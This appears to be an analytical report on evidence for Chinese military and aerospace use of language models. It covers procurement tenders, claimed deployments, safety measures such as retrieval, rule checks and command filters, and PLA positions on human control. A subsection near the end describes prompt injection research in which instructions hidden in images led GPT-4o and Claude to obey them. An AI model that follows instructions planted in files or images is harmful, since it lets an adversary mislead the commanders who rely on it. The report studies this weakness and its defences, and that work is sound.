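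The best measured evidence on language models steering spacecraft comes from a video game. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes an agent that came second in a competition in which software flies one simulated spacecraft towards another that tries to get away. Every few seconds or less, the model receives positions and speeds as text and chooses a direction of thrust. The table gives results for one of the competition's scenarios.

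| Pilot | Average closest distance | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 200 m and 328 m in two tests | about 37% |
| GPT-3.5, with a worked example and step-by-step reasoning | 22 m | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 141 m | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 50 flights | 30 m | 0% |
| Simple program that flew the 50 training flights | 36 m | not given |
| Human player | 6 m | not given |

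Runs here usually fail because the model wrote its command in the wrong format, which stopped the simulation or froze the agent. The distances for the fine-tuning tests cover only successful runs, so an agent that fails a third of the time looks better than it is.

The fine-tuned Llama came closer to its target than the simple program it had learned from, but the best Llama version used more than three times as much fuel as the program. The competition's score also counts speed and fuel, and lower is better. The program scored 64 and the best Llama version scored 184. A paper that reported only distance would have made the language model look better than the program.

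Delay was part of the problem. The fine-tuned Llama models took about 3.4 seconds to answer, and at their approach speeds of 18 to 27 metres a second, the distance to the target could change by 60 to 90 metres in that time. The GPT agents appear much quicker in the paper's table of response times, but the first column of that table matches the competition scores to the last digit. The scoring formula gives nearly the same values, so the column probably contains scores pasted into the wrong table.

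Another failure came from a mistake in the instructions people wrote for a GPT agent. They included a hint to accelerate towards the target, so the agent kept accelerating and flew past it. If an agent did this unchecked on a real spacecraft, it might not have enough fuel left to come back.

The game also simplifies orbits, and both models are now old. Newer ones should reason better, but they still have to answer in time. In *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain*, Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) judged OpenAI's o1 too slow for live flying. They also found language models had trouble with raw decimal numbers and with directions relative to the spacecraft, so they gave the model pictures of the game's dashboard as well.

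## How to tell a research paper from a system in use

Journalists and analysts sometimes write that China has "deployed" an AI system when their evidence is a paper, a product launch or a request for bids. Readers can check such a claim by asking what document would prove it and whether anyone has produced one.

| Rung | What would prove it | Chinese terms | A known case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
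| Proposal | A paper or patent describing a design | 提出, 设计 | A Beihang patent on drone-swarm decisions |
| Simulation | A paper that explains the test and its results | 仿真 | The wargame agents |
| Prototype | Test records for a named version on its real hardware | 样机, 原型系统 | Norinco's P60 vehicle, at most |
| Tender | The PLA body's own notice | 招标公告 | Requests that name DeepSeek |
| Contract award | A notice naming the winner and usually the price | 中标公告 | Servers from the company 100 Trust |
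| Delivery | The buyer's acceptance record | 验收 | An intelligence model, on the seller's word |
| Exercise | An official report naming the software, unit, place and date | 演习, 演练 | A Norinco strike system, which may contain no language model |
| Routine use | Months of user reports, manuals or maintenance records | 列装, 常态化 | The astronauts' assistant Wukong, in part |

Systems don't always go through these stages in order. A PLA unit can publish a tender for software that doesn't exist yet, and a laboratory can fly a prototype that nobody wants to buy. So it is safer to look for a document for each stage than to assume that a system at a late stage has passed all the earlier ones.

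*Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), from the US Army Research Laboratory's press office, is good evidence of an exercise because it names the software (COA-GPT), the event (PC-C6) and the place (Fort Irwin, California). It still calls the platform experimental. Chinese military reporters disclose less. 张 and colleagues describe a Rocket Force drill in detail, but they call the unit only "a certain brigade" (某旅) and don't name the software or mention a language model. A PLA unit could therefore use an agent every day and outsiders might be unable to confirm it.

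### DeepSeek and Qwen in the tenders

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred such documents in that period would be only about one notice in 45,000.

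Private companies won most of the contracts for these tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers around Huawei's chips. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi, but Cheung and Lau describe them all as contracts for AI hardware. Running an agent requires a server, but these purchases don't show that the buyers have agents.

A Reuters review from the same month, which The Jerusalem Post carried, covered hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. These counts are compatible with Jamestown's, because Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders and Reuters could not verify them all. Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

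McFaul and Bresnick's ETO article of April 2026 describes individual procurement requests. In August 2025, one PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, drafting documents, comparing images and analysing flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model, so a tender that mentions DeepSeek may involve an American base model.

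McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the tenders don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, but elsewhere in the article they write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". "Requesting" would fit the documents they quote better than "deploying".

Haver's evidence on intelligence work is one rung higher. In the June 2025 study, Haver judges that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI and is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence. The second judgement is based on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence, which would count as delivery if the PLA confirmed it. Haver adds that it is unclear how far the PLA will integrate such tools and how well they will work.

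Cheung and Lau write that most police applications of DeepSeek are still pilots and that officers mostly use the model to draft documents and do other basic tasks. This is plausible, but for evidence they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024 and so can't show how the police used DeepSeek in 2025.

Military papers that praise DeepSeek are also weak evidence that their authors have used it much. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who consider R1 too large for small platforms and prefer the "more compact V3". But the full versions of both models have 671 billion weights, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. The mistake may come from the experts or from the English summary. Other papers compare DeepSeek's size and training energy with GPT-4's, but OpenAI published neither figure when it released GPT-4, so those comparisons must rest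 on estimates.

### Norinco's P60

Norinco, China's state-owned land-weapons group, unveiled the P60 in February 2025. Reuters describes it as a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements as an early example of what DeepSeek could do for the armed forces.

"Powered by DeepSeek" could mean several things. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so Norinco had less than six weeks to add it, unless the company used an earlier model. At full speed the vehicle covers about 14 metres a second, so conventional software probably does the steering. The language model might turn spoken orders into tasks, but Reuters does not report what the model does.

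An unveiling is at most evidence of a prototype. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review had been built, and Norinco did not answer its questions. A test report that separated the language model's contribution from the driving software's would strengthen the case for a working prototype. An acceptance record would show that the PLA had received the vehicle.

Another Norinco product seems to have got closer to use. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a strike system that dispatched drones in a PLA exercise, while people still gave the commands to fire. The article's account of the system's autonomy comes from a video shown at Norinco's stand at an air show. The article doesn't mention a language model in the system, so it isn't evidence that language model agents have been used in exercises.

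### DataExa's Tianji and its eight seconds

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere, reports that a PLA joint operations command centre used Tianji to shorten a chain of tasks, from assessing a threat to assessing the damage from an attack, to eight seconds. The article draws mostly on the company's own material.

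Nobody can assess the damage until the attack has happened, and many weapons take longer than eight seconds to arrive, so the eight-second figure probably covers only computing time or comes from a simulation. To judge it, readers also need a baseline time for comparison, an error rate and the time people spent checking the results.

The product itself is more believable than the eight-second figure, because its hardware specification at least makes sense. DataExa offers models with 7 billion to more than 130 billion weights, and the largest apparently needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or 384 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per weight, a 130-billion-weight model takes up 260 gigabytes, which fits in that memory.

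The customer list includes many of the PLA's main branches and academies, but it doesn't show what each bought. DataExa was founded in 2014, so some customers may have bought other software years before Tianji existed. The list is also out of date, because it still includes the Strategic Support Force.

China: Technosphere links to one procurement document, for a training platform "based on [a] large model" that DataExa supplied to a customer in Changsha. The newsletter suggests that the customer might be the National University of Defense Technology. The document is evidence of a sale, but of a different system from the one in the eight-second claim. In March 2026, DataExa launched a newer product, MilClaw, which is a military version of the open agent OpenClaw. The newsletter gives no sign of a buyer for it.

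Defense One also describes a military model called Tianji, but names U-Tenet as its maker. Readers should compare the companies' Chinese names before deciding whether the two accounts describe the same product.

### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November about American companies that use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report concentrates on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The PLA is a side issue in the report.

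ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes procurement records, cited in the US report, which indicate that the PLA "sought" servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The PLA also "explored" using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks, for software development and AI agents. But the story opens with a stronger claim, that the PLA is "actively using" advanced models in cyber training. According to a disclaimer, AI reworded the story from an agency feed and no human editor reviewed it.

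The ETO article quotes the story's phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" from a tender that a military unit in Anhui published in March 2025. The committees and the Georgetown researchers are probably describing the same document, so a reader should count it only once.

The passage on isolated networks matters more for agents. Models with downloadable weights can run offline, so the arrangement is technically plausible. But "explored" could refer to a trial, a study or a request for bids, and ChinaTechNews gives no unit or date. Anyone using the claim would need to find the passage in the committees' own report and check the document behind it. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence that the public can't assess.

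### Whether the PLA has deployed the battalion staff agent

The boldest claim of deployment concerns the National University of Defense Technology's battalion staff agent, whose published test was a simulated landing. CW Pakistan uses "Deploys" in its headline and "has reportedly deployed" in its first sentence, but then attributes a narrower claim to the paper, that the team has embedded the agent in a command platform "capable of supporting battalion-level operations".

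That statement would be true whether the platform was in a university laboratory, on trial with one battalion, or in service across the army. "Capable of supporting" describes what the platform could do, and doesn't show that any battalion has it.

CW Pakistan also reports that the researchers suggest their agent may be the first autonomous command tool in frontline operations. If they wrote that, they are claiming the agent is in use, and the claim needs a unit and a date. "Autonomous command tool" would also be a strange description of software that advises a commander. The original Chinese sentence would help clarify the claim, because 部署 ("deploy") in a computing paper often means only that someone installed the software on a machine. 列装, which means issuing equipment to units, would be much stronger evidence of military use.

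Other headlines differ on whether the system has been deployed. 1001rss ran the headline *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* above the opening of a South China Morning Post story, in which the command tent is part of a simulated assault. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* cites the same newspaper but describes China as "testing" the system. The Baidu affair is a reason for caution because it began with the same newspaper and journal.

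Based on the published evidence, the agent is at the simulation stage. It could be classed as a prototype if the paper named the platform and showed that the test ran on it. Classing it as deployed would require evidence from outside the research team, such as an acceptance record or a report from a battalion that uses the agent.

### Who gains from a higher rung

Vendors have the most obvious motive to exaggerate, because a customer list helps them win contracts. Chinese researchers also have a motive, because they can make a better case for funding with a system in use than with a design. But their papers must also pass a secrecy review, and it would be a little surprising if reviewers cleared a frank account of a new frontline command system. The PLA might also approve such a paper to impress foreign readers.

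Some American analysts and politicians use the same evidence to argue for restrictions. McFaul and Bresnick published their article ahead of a congressional committee's discussion of limits on chip exports, and openly argue that such limits would slow the PLA. The chairmen behind the House report want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and build American alternatives. Their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), is clearly advocacy. These motives don't make the tenders false, but they are a reason to check whether the analyst's wording matches the document's.

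Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. Its spokesman told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". The tenders for Nvidia hardware show that some PLA buyers still preferred American chips, but they don't show how many chips those buyers obtained.

Much of the English-language reporting also depends on research by one analyst, Cheung. The Jamestown articles, the 2025 Reuters review and the 2026 one that AsiaOne carried all draw on it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

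### The highest rung for command, aviation and space

| Use | Best supported rung | Higher claims that need proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command agents | Simulation for the agents; tenders and awards for DeepSeek tools and servers | Delivery of Tianji; deployment of the battalion staff agent |
| Aircraft design | Use in one design office, on a senior engineer's word | None |
| Drones and flight analysis | Prototype for a civilian research drone; tender for military systems | The P60's makers claim a comparable ability on land |
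| Help for astronauts | About a month of use in orbit | Shorter task times |
| Models on satellites | Trials in orbit | A language model controlling a satellite |

For command, the most important gap is between awards and exercises. None of these sources identifies a language model agent that a named PLA unit used in an exercise. Given the secrecy, this is only weak evidence that no unit has used one. Nouwens concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, and considers AI-enabled command a distant prospect.

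The aviation case comes from AVIC's Shenyang design institute. Cheung and Lau report that the head of its science and technology committee, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek. A user's statement is better evidence than a seller's, but the committee head praised the model's "potential" for aeronautical research, which suggests early use. The statement also concerns engineers' desk work, and the evidence for use on crewed military aircraft in flight still consists of proposals.

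The best evidence of actual use comes from space, where astronauts have worked with Wukong, though a month of use is little evidence that it is routine. The claim that a model controls a satellite is still based on reports from launch week, which support only the conclusion that a prototype is in orbit.

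## How to extract the safety measures from a technical paper

A system's stage of development doesn't show how safe it is. Researchers can build good safeguards into a simulation, and an army can issue software that has hardly any. Chinese papers often scatter the safeguards between the method section, the limitations and the outlook, so it helps to collect them under three headings:

1. A named hazard, such as "the model cites a document that doesn't exist". "Insufficient reliability" is too vague to test.
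2. A measure against that hazard.
3. A test of the measure. The researchers create the hazard on purpose, run the system with the measure and without it, and count the difference.

Most papers have the first two, but far fewer have the third. A good overall score can't replace the third, because the safety measure may have contributed nothing to that score.

### The risks in a People's Armed Police review

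Gao and colleagues at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police give one of the fuller lists of risks in their 2024 review of military uses of large models.

| Risk | What they propose |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucination, partly because military data is scarce and poor | Better labelled data, artificial data and retrieval |
| Leaks of classified information | Models that run offline on a physically isolated network |
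| Misleading advice to commanders | Regular checks of the output, and designated supervisors |
| Bias in the training data | Checks on where data came from, what it contains and who labelled it |
| No agreed way to compare base models | Several rounds of tests, with more military experts as judges |
| Reasoning that nobody can inspect | Small specialist models for individual tasks |

The paper tests none of these measures. It says large models cannot plan complex military missions, schedule resources or carry out tasks, so it calls for specialist models to do that work. Yet in its earthquake scenario, the large model draws up the plan for moving rescuers in. A reader of any such paper should check which component makes the plan.

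The phrase 人在回路 ("human in the loop") also needs careful reading, because in this review it mostly refers to people who label data, improve prompts and grade answers. A commander's low grade may improve the next plan without stopping the current one.

In the 2026 drone review, Shao and colleagues cover "safety risks and protection mechanisms" (安全风险与防护机制) in the closing discussion, which is where to look in most reviews. Reviews seldom include original tests, so a reader has to follow the citation for each protection to the paper that tested it.

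Gao's team singles out leaks and misled decisions as major harms but doesn't rank the other risks. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to rank the risks of language models in general. It separates risks inside the model from risks that arise in use, then grades each as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from computer security.

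### A catalogue of measures

| Measure | Term to search for | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval and citations | 检索增强 | Facts the model would otherwise invent or misremember | Errors in the documents, and citations that don't support the claim |
| Fixed output format | 结构化输出 | Missing fields and commands that don't exist | A valid value that is wrong |
| Rules or a knowledge graph | 规则校验, 知识图谱 | Contradictions with recorded facts | Anything the rules or records leave out |
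| Second model as reviewer | 审核, 评审 | Slips that the first model made by chance | Mistakes that both models make |
| Conventional limit on commands | 安全约束 | Forbidden actions, whatever the model's reasons | Wrong goals, and dangers the sensors don't detect |
| Human approval | 人工确认 | Mistakes a person has the time and knowledge to notice | Plausible mistakes, especially under time pressure |
| Isolated network | 物理隔离 | Leaks to an outside provider | Hallucinations, and harmful text in files that staff bring in |

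### Retrieval and citations

*AviationLLM* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured what retrieval adds to a system that answers questions from trainee pilots and mechanics. The researchers work at Wuhan University and a technology company of the airline China Eastern. Aviation training experts scored 100 answers from each version of the system on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Average score | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
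| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4.43 | 4.83 |
| Being up to date | 3.75 | 4.63 |
| Fluency | 3.43 | 4.25 |

Accuracy rose the least. The large rise in fluency is a little suspicious, because looking up a regulation shouldn't make a model's sentences much smoother. The experts may have given higher fluency scores to answers they liked overall. Wan and colleagues don't mention whether the experts knew which version produced each answer.

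An average also hides the worst answers. A system could score 4.83 by giving 83 perfect answers and 17 slightly flawed ones, or by giving 96 perfect answers and four that are almost completely wrong. The second system would be much more dangerous for a pilot, so a safety paper should report the number of serious errors as well as the average.

Citations help only if someone can use them to check the answer. The SpaceHMchat paper, which describes a spacecraft power assistant, reports how many of the assistant's citations led to a real document. That catches invented references, but a real document may not support the sentence that cites it. Researchers can test for this by having someone look for the supporting passage for a sample of claims. They can also ask questions that the documents don't answer and count how often the system responds that the answer isn't there.

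### Fixed formats and rule checks

A value can pass a format check and still be wrong. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the language models often identified the right type of action but got the runway or a restriction on movement wrong. Their scores fell markedly when the researchers gave dangerous errors more weight and required every part of the structured output to be correct. Results were about ten times worse with realistic voice input.

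Engineers can prove that control software meets a requirement, but first someone has to write the requirement in formal logic. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese spacecraft project that uses a language model for part of this job. The project combines a fixed format with a dictionary of approved terms. Some of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering and the China Academy of Space Technology.

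Their target language is linear temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. For example, G(red → X ¬green) means that whenever a traffic light is red, it will not be green at the next step. G stands for "always", X for "next" and ¬ for "not". The method has three stages:

1. A dictionary, built from the software's own interface tables with help from experts, turns phrases into variables. "The sun is detected" becomes flagSP = TRUE.
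2. A language model rewrites the requirement in a template with slots for the operating mode, condition, component, timing and action.
3. Fixed rules turn the completed template into logic, without using the language model.

The method reached 85% precision and 88% recall on 79 requirements from real spacecraft control systems. At those rates, a team that needed 100 formulas would get 88 correct ones and about 16 wrong ones, and 12 would be missing. The fixed rules ensure that all the formulas are valid logic, so a syntax check won't catch the wrong ones.

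The paper shows how easily this can happen. One requirement applies once a spacecraft has turned at less than 0.15 degrees a second on every axis for 44.8 seconds. The text translates this condition as dwCount > 44.8 s, but a figure gives the opposite, dwCount <= 44.8 s. Both are valid expressions, and one of them is probably just a slip in preparing the paper.

Rule checks share this weakness when the rules and the answer come from the same source, as when CAOP cross-checks carrier records against its own knowledge base. It helps if the rules come from somewhere else, such as the laws of motion or a list of vehicles that another office maintains.

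### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model helps more when it differs more from the model it reviews. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes and the reviewer catches 80% of those it can detect. Two mistakes get through if the reviewer can detect all ten, but six get through if the two models share a blind spot that covers five of them.

*PHOENIX*, the satellite design, has this problem because its Safety Agent and Supervisor are copies of the same small model. The readback checker SCOPE is better designed here because its language model reviews the labels of a small classifier that works quite differently. The SCOPE paper also measures how much the language model added. Papers that use a reviewing agent should report the same kind of comparison, and how many correct answers the reviewer changed to wrong ones.

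In *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, Jin and Bao (2026) argue that older methods struggle with the large and varied data from tests of military AI. They propose a system that analyses the data using a language model and methods for separating cause from coincidence. This could save a lot of work, but the system itself would also need to be tested.

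### Conventional limits on what the model may command

The clearest Chinese test of a safety measure comes from a simulation in which one drone follows another among obstacles. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, mostly from Northwestern Polytechnical University, put a mathematical check between a language model and the drone. The model chooses an action in words, such as a direction to move in. The check treats this as a range of possible directions, because the drone may not follow the instruction exactly, and calculates:

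*h* = (smallest distance to the surface of any obstacle, for the worst direction in the range) − safety margin

The action passes the check if *h* is zero or more. If it fails, a different controller steers the drone away. That controller is also a language model, so the check is the only conventional part.

Zhao and colleagues ran the system with and without the check, and with and without retrieval from a store of knowledge about flying.

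| Version | Runs that succeeded | Steps without danger | Runs without any danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check and retrieval | 80% | 99.68% | 85% |
| Check only | 55% | 99.05% | 90% |
| Retrieval only | 70% | 97.12% | 45% |
| Neither | 50% | 98.81% | 60% |

The two safety columns give readers very different impressions, because 97.12% of steps were safe but over half of those runs included at least one dangerous moment. The figure per run or per flight is more useful, because a single collision can crash a drone.

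The percentages of runs are all multiples of five, which fits 20 runs per version. If so, 35 of the 40 runs with the check were free of danger, compared with 21 of 40 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the check, retrieval seems to have led the drone to take more risks, but the difference between 60% and 45% would be only three runs.

Zhao and colleagues call their system's safety "provable", but the proof holds only if a safe command exists for every direction the check considers, and the formula treats obstacles as spheres of known size and position. In the paper's tests, 15% of runs with the full system still included danger. They also write that safety stays high regardless of the language model's size, but danger-free runs fell from 85% with the largest Qwen model to 65% with the smallest.

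Checking commands doesn't always improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two safeguards for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation. The drones use a trained policy that contains no language model. Blocking commands that looked unsafe one step ahead brought no measurable improvement. Giving the policy a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions, and letting it respond, cut near-collisions by 90%.

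According to the researchers, the policy had learned to avoid conflicts over several steps, and the one-step check kept interrupting it. In the MIT docking experiment, by contrast, a filter on thrust commands kept every controller out of the forbidden zone. The results may differ because that zone was fixed, while other aircraft move. Whatever the reason, a reader can't assume that a safeguard that worked for one vehicle will work for another.

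### Human approval and isolated networks

Designers mention human approval more often than any other safety measure, but they test it the least. In the Aiwu system, a person confirms the task, people and place the model has identified before any other software acts on them. This is a good point to ask for approval, because a commander can check three items quickly, while a finished plan of several pages is much harder to check. Planting mistakes in what the person is asked to approve, as suggested for the mechanics' fault reports, would test either kind of approval.

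Isolating a network protects secrets but does not reduce hallucination. It can also make answers worse, because an isolated model can't look up new information. Gao and colleagues recognise this drawback and suggest dividing military tasks into finer categories, so that each task gets a suitable balance between isolation and performance.

Chinese aviation security researchers are more sceptical of both measures. *A Review and Prospect of Cybersecurity Research on Air Traffic Management Systems* concludes that physical isolation, spare equipment, secrecy about the design and having a person in the loop can no longer ensure security, though it still describes people as the last line of defence. It recommends placing detectors across the network to look for abnormal behaviour. It also points out that strict airworthiness rules, themselves a protection, delay new security technology because any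 change to an aircraft's systems must comply with them.

### Prompt injection in command systems

A file that staff carry into an isolated network can contain instructions meant for the model, an attack called prompt injection. It works because language models "cannot distinguish between malicious and trusted user instructions", according to a Defense News article on military chatbots.

Jiang Biyi and colleagues published 军事指挥系统视觉语言模型提示注入攻击与防御 in the journal *Command Information System and Technology* in 2025. The title mentions both prompt injection attacks and defences for models that read images in military command systems. Cheung reports that researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written instructions in images, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude obeyed them. Going by the titles in the notes, Cheung is describing Jiang's paper.

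Cheung doesn't describe the defence or give its result, so the summary is evidence that the weakness exists, but not that the defence works. Cheung also presents the work as research on hijacking Western models, while the title suggests that the purpose is to find out how a command system could be misled and to protect it. The two purposes are compatible, and the paper should show how much space each gets.

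A reader should look for three numbers in the paper: the share of attacks that succeeded without the defence, the share that succeeded with it, and the share of harmless images that the defence blocked. The third is easy to overlook, but without it the reader can't tell whether the defence stops attacks simply by blocking most images. The reader should also check whether the attackers knew about the defence and could adapt to it, and whether the team tested it on a model that a Chinese command post could run offline.

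### What the authors mean by safety

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and thieves). A translator has to choose one and can easily choose the wrong one. The measures a paper describes are a better guide than the translated word to what its authors are worried about.

| Work | Main concern | Test of the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
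| Gao and colleagues | Secrecy, then accuracy | None |
| *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* | Accuracy of military information | None |
| Wan and colleagues | Accuracy | Expert scores with and without retrieval |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy of formal requirements | Scores for the whole method |
| Zhao and colleagues | Collisions with obstacles | Runs with and without the check |
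| *A Review and Prospect of Cybersecurity Research on Air Traffic Management Systems* | Robustness to attack, and the accidents an attack could cause | None of its own |

Only two of the six report results with and without the safety measure, and both come from teams that built a system. The Academy of Military Sciences study of ChatGPT-like tools uses 情报 for "intelligence", which means military information rather than mental ability, so its warning of catastrophic consequences is about commanders acting on bad information.

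Harm to people gets the least attention in the military work. Gao and colleagues mention ethics in a list of problems but propose nothing specific to protect civilians. Zhao's team counts a run as safe if the drone avoids the obstacles, so the measure doesn't cover people on the ground or what happens to the drone being followed. The air traffic review, by contrast, starts from the danger to lives and property and examines how a security failure could cause an accident.

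### Alignment, uncertainty and formal verification

Little published Chinese work on these three subjects seems to deal specifically with language models in aerospace or defence. The words appear, but often with a narrower meaning than a reader might expect.

Alignment usually means making a model behave as people intend. Wan and colleagues use the term for training a model on 9,740 pairs of answers, so that it learns to prefer answers prepared under expert guidance to cruder ones from an untrained model. This is useful in a training aid, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a harmful order. Gao and colleagues describe the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, and want military models to reflect military values as well. They leave open how to define the preferences used to train such models. They also use 对齐 ("align") for matching a subtask to the right piece of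 software, so a search for the word will also find passages that have nothing to do with values.

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A commander could then tell which answers need checking. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a general review with authors at several Chinese institutes, finds that existing calibration methods need adapting for generated text and that smaller models need better calibration. The second finding is a problem for military users who choose small models so they can run them offline. The closest aviation example is the "unknown" label that SCOPE's classifier gives to unfamiliar radio exchanges.

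Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Ma's team comes closest to doing this, but the proofs would be about conventional spacecraft software, and the language model only helps write the formulas that engineers should prove. This can be safe even though the model makes mistakes, provided that an engineer checks every formula and looks for missing ones.

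## What Chinese official positions require of human control

Chinese officials and military writers insist that people must keep control of military AI, though designers can also add a human approval step for their own engineering reasons. To judge how an official or military statement applies to a particular agent, a reader needs to know who issued it, whether it is binding, and whether it covers software that only gives advice.

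### The commander's final authority in *PLA Daily*

*PLA Daily* is the armed forces' official newspaper and the best public guide to what they are willing to say. Lim collected more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026, then selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control.

| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
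| Give a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, not from much greater emphasis on the message. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have run about 117 such articles in 2025, so the higher share explains only about 36 of the 108 extra articles. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those that carry the message rose only a little.

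Lim counted the articles by searching their full text for combinations of nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim treats the counts as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language.

A keyword search could also count a description of foreign forces as a statement of the PLA's own position. For example, in an October 2026 *PLA Daily* article, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, Li and Ji wrote that several foreign armies are building command systems in which AI assists and humans make the final decision. Searching for "human in the loop" can mislead too, because some Chinese authors use the phrase for people who label training data. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed just over 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found that the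 PLA expects large advantages from AI but also acknowledges malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by an enemy.

Commanders can keep final authority without approving every action. Lim reports that the newspaper accepts the usual progression from "in the loop" to "out of the loop", with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene. A drone that acts alone within limits set by a commander could therefore fit the newspaper's position.

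The newspaper's main reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, a *PLA Daily* article that People's Daily Online carried on 3 December 2026, gives the same reason. It credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, and people with understanding complex situations and making value judgements. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how good the software is, so higher test scores would not refute it. But it requires little actual control, because a commander can be responsible for a decision without having had time to examine it.

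Li and Ji, of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, write that when algorithms assess the results of an attack, the software's speed multiplies the harm from a misjudgement. They want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside such systems. An engineer could build both and test them, for example by checking whether the logs record who accepted each assessment and what that person saw.

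### The purge of experienced commanders

In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu headed the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. By August, five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 had gone. Lim sees a contradiction in the PLA calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while it is running out of them.

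Probasco and colleagues suggest that China's leaders want decision-support software partly to compensate for weak officers. Lim found almost no support for this in *PLA Daily*. Lim argues that if Xi does want AI to substitute for commanders, he would be imposing it on an institution that has publicly committed itself to the opposite view.

Lim's second argument is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear in the purge have a reason to send only good news upwards, and that software relying on readiness reports, logistics records or personnel files would inherit their distortions. Systems that work mainly from sensors are much less exposed. Lim counted some 340 articles on AI and data quality, so the newspaper recognises that bad data makes bad models. It also used the term 数据造假 ("data fabrication") 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But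 Lim found no article that connected fear of the purge with the quality of the data that military AI would use.

Lim is cautious about interpreting this silence. Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorisation, so officers may see the problem but be unable to discuss it in print. Their private beliefs also can't be determined from the newspaper, and the reasons for removing the two generals remain uncertain.

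Lim's claim about Xi's motives is less well supported than the counts. Empty posts and spending on AI fit Lim's explanation, but they would also fit a leader who wanted both loyal officers and modern equipment. Lim also goes too far in writing that every fabricated exercise result "becomes training data". Developers choose what to train on, and Lim doesn't identify a model trained on such results. Even without that training, a staff agent could do harm by retrieving a false readiness report and summarising it well.

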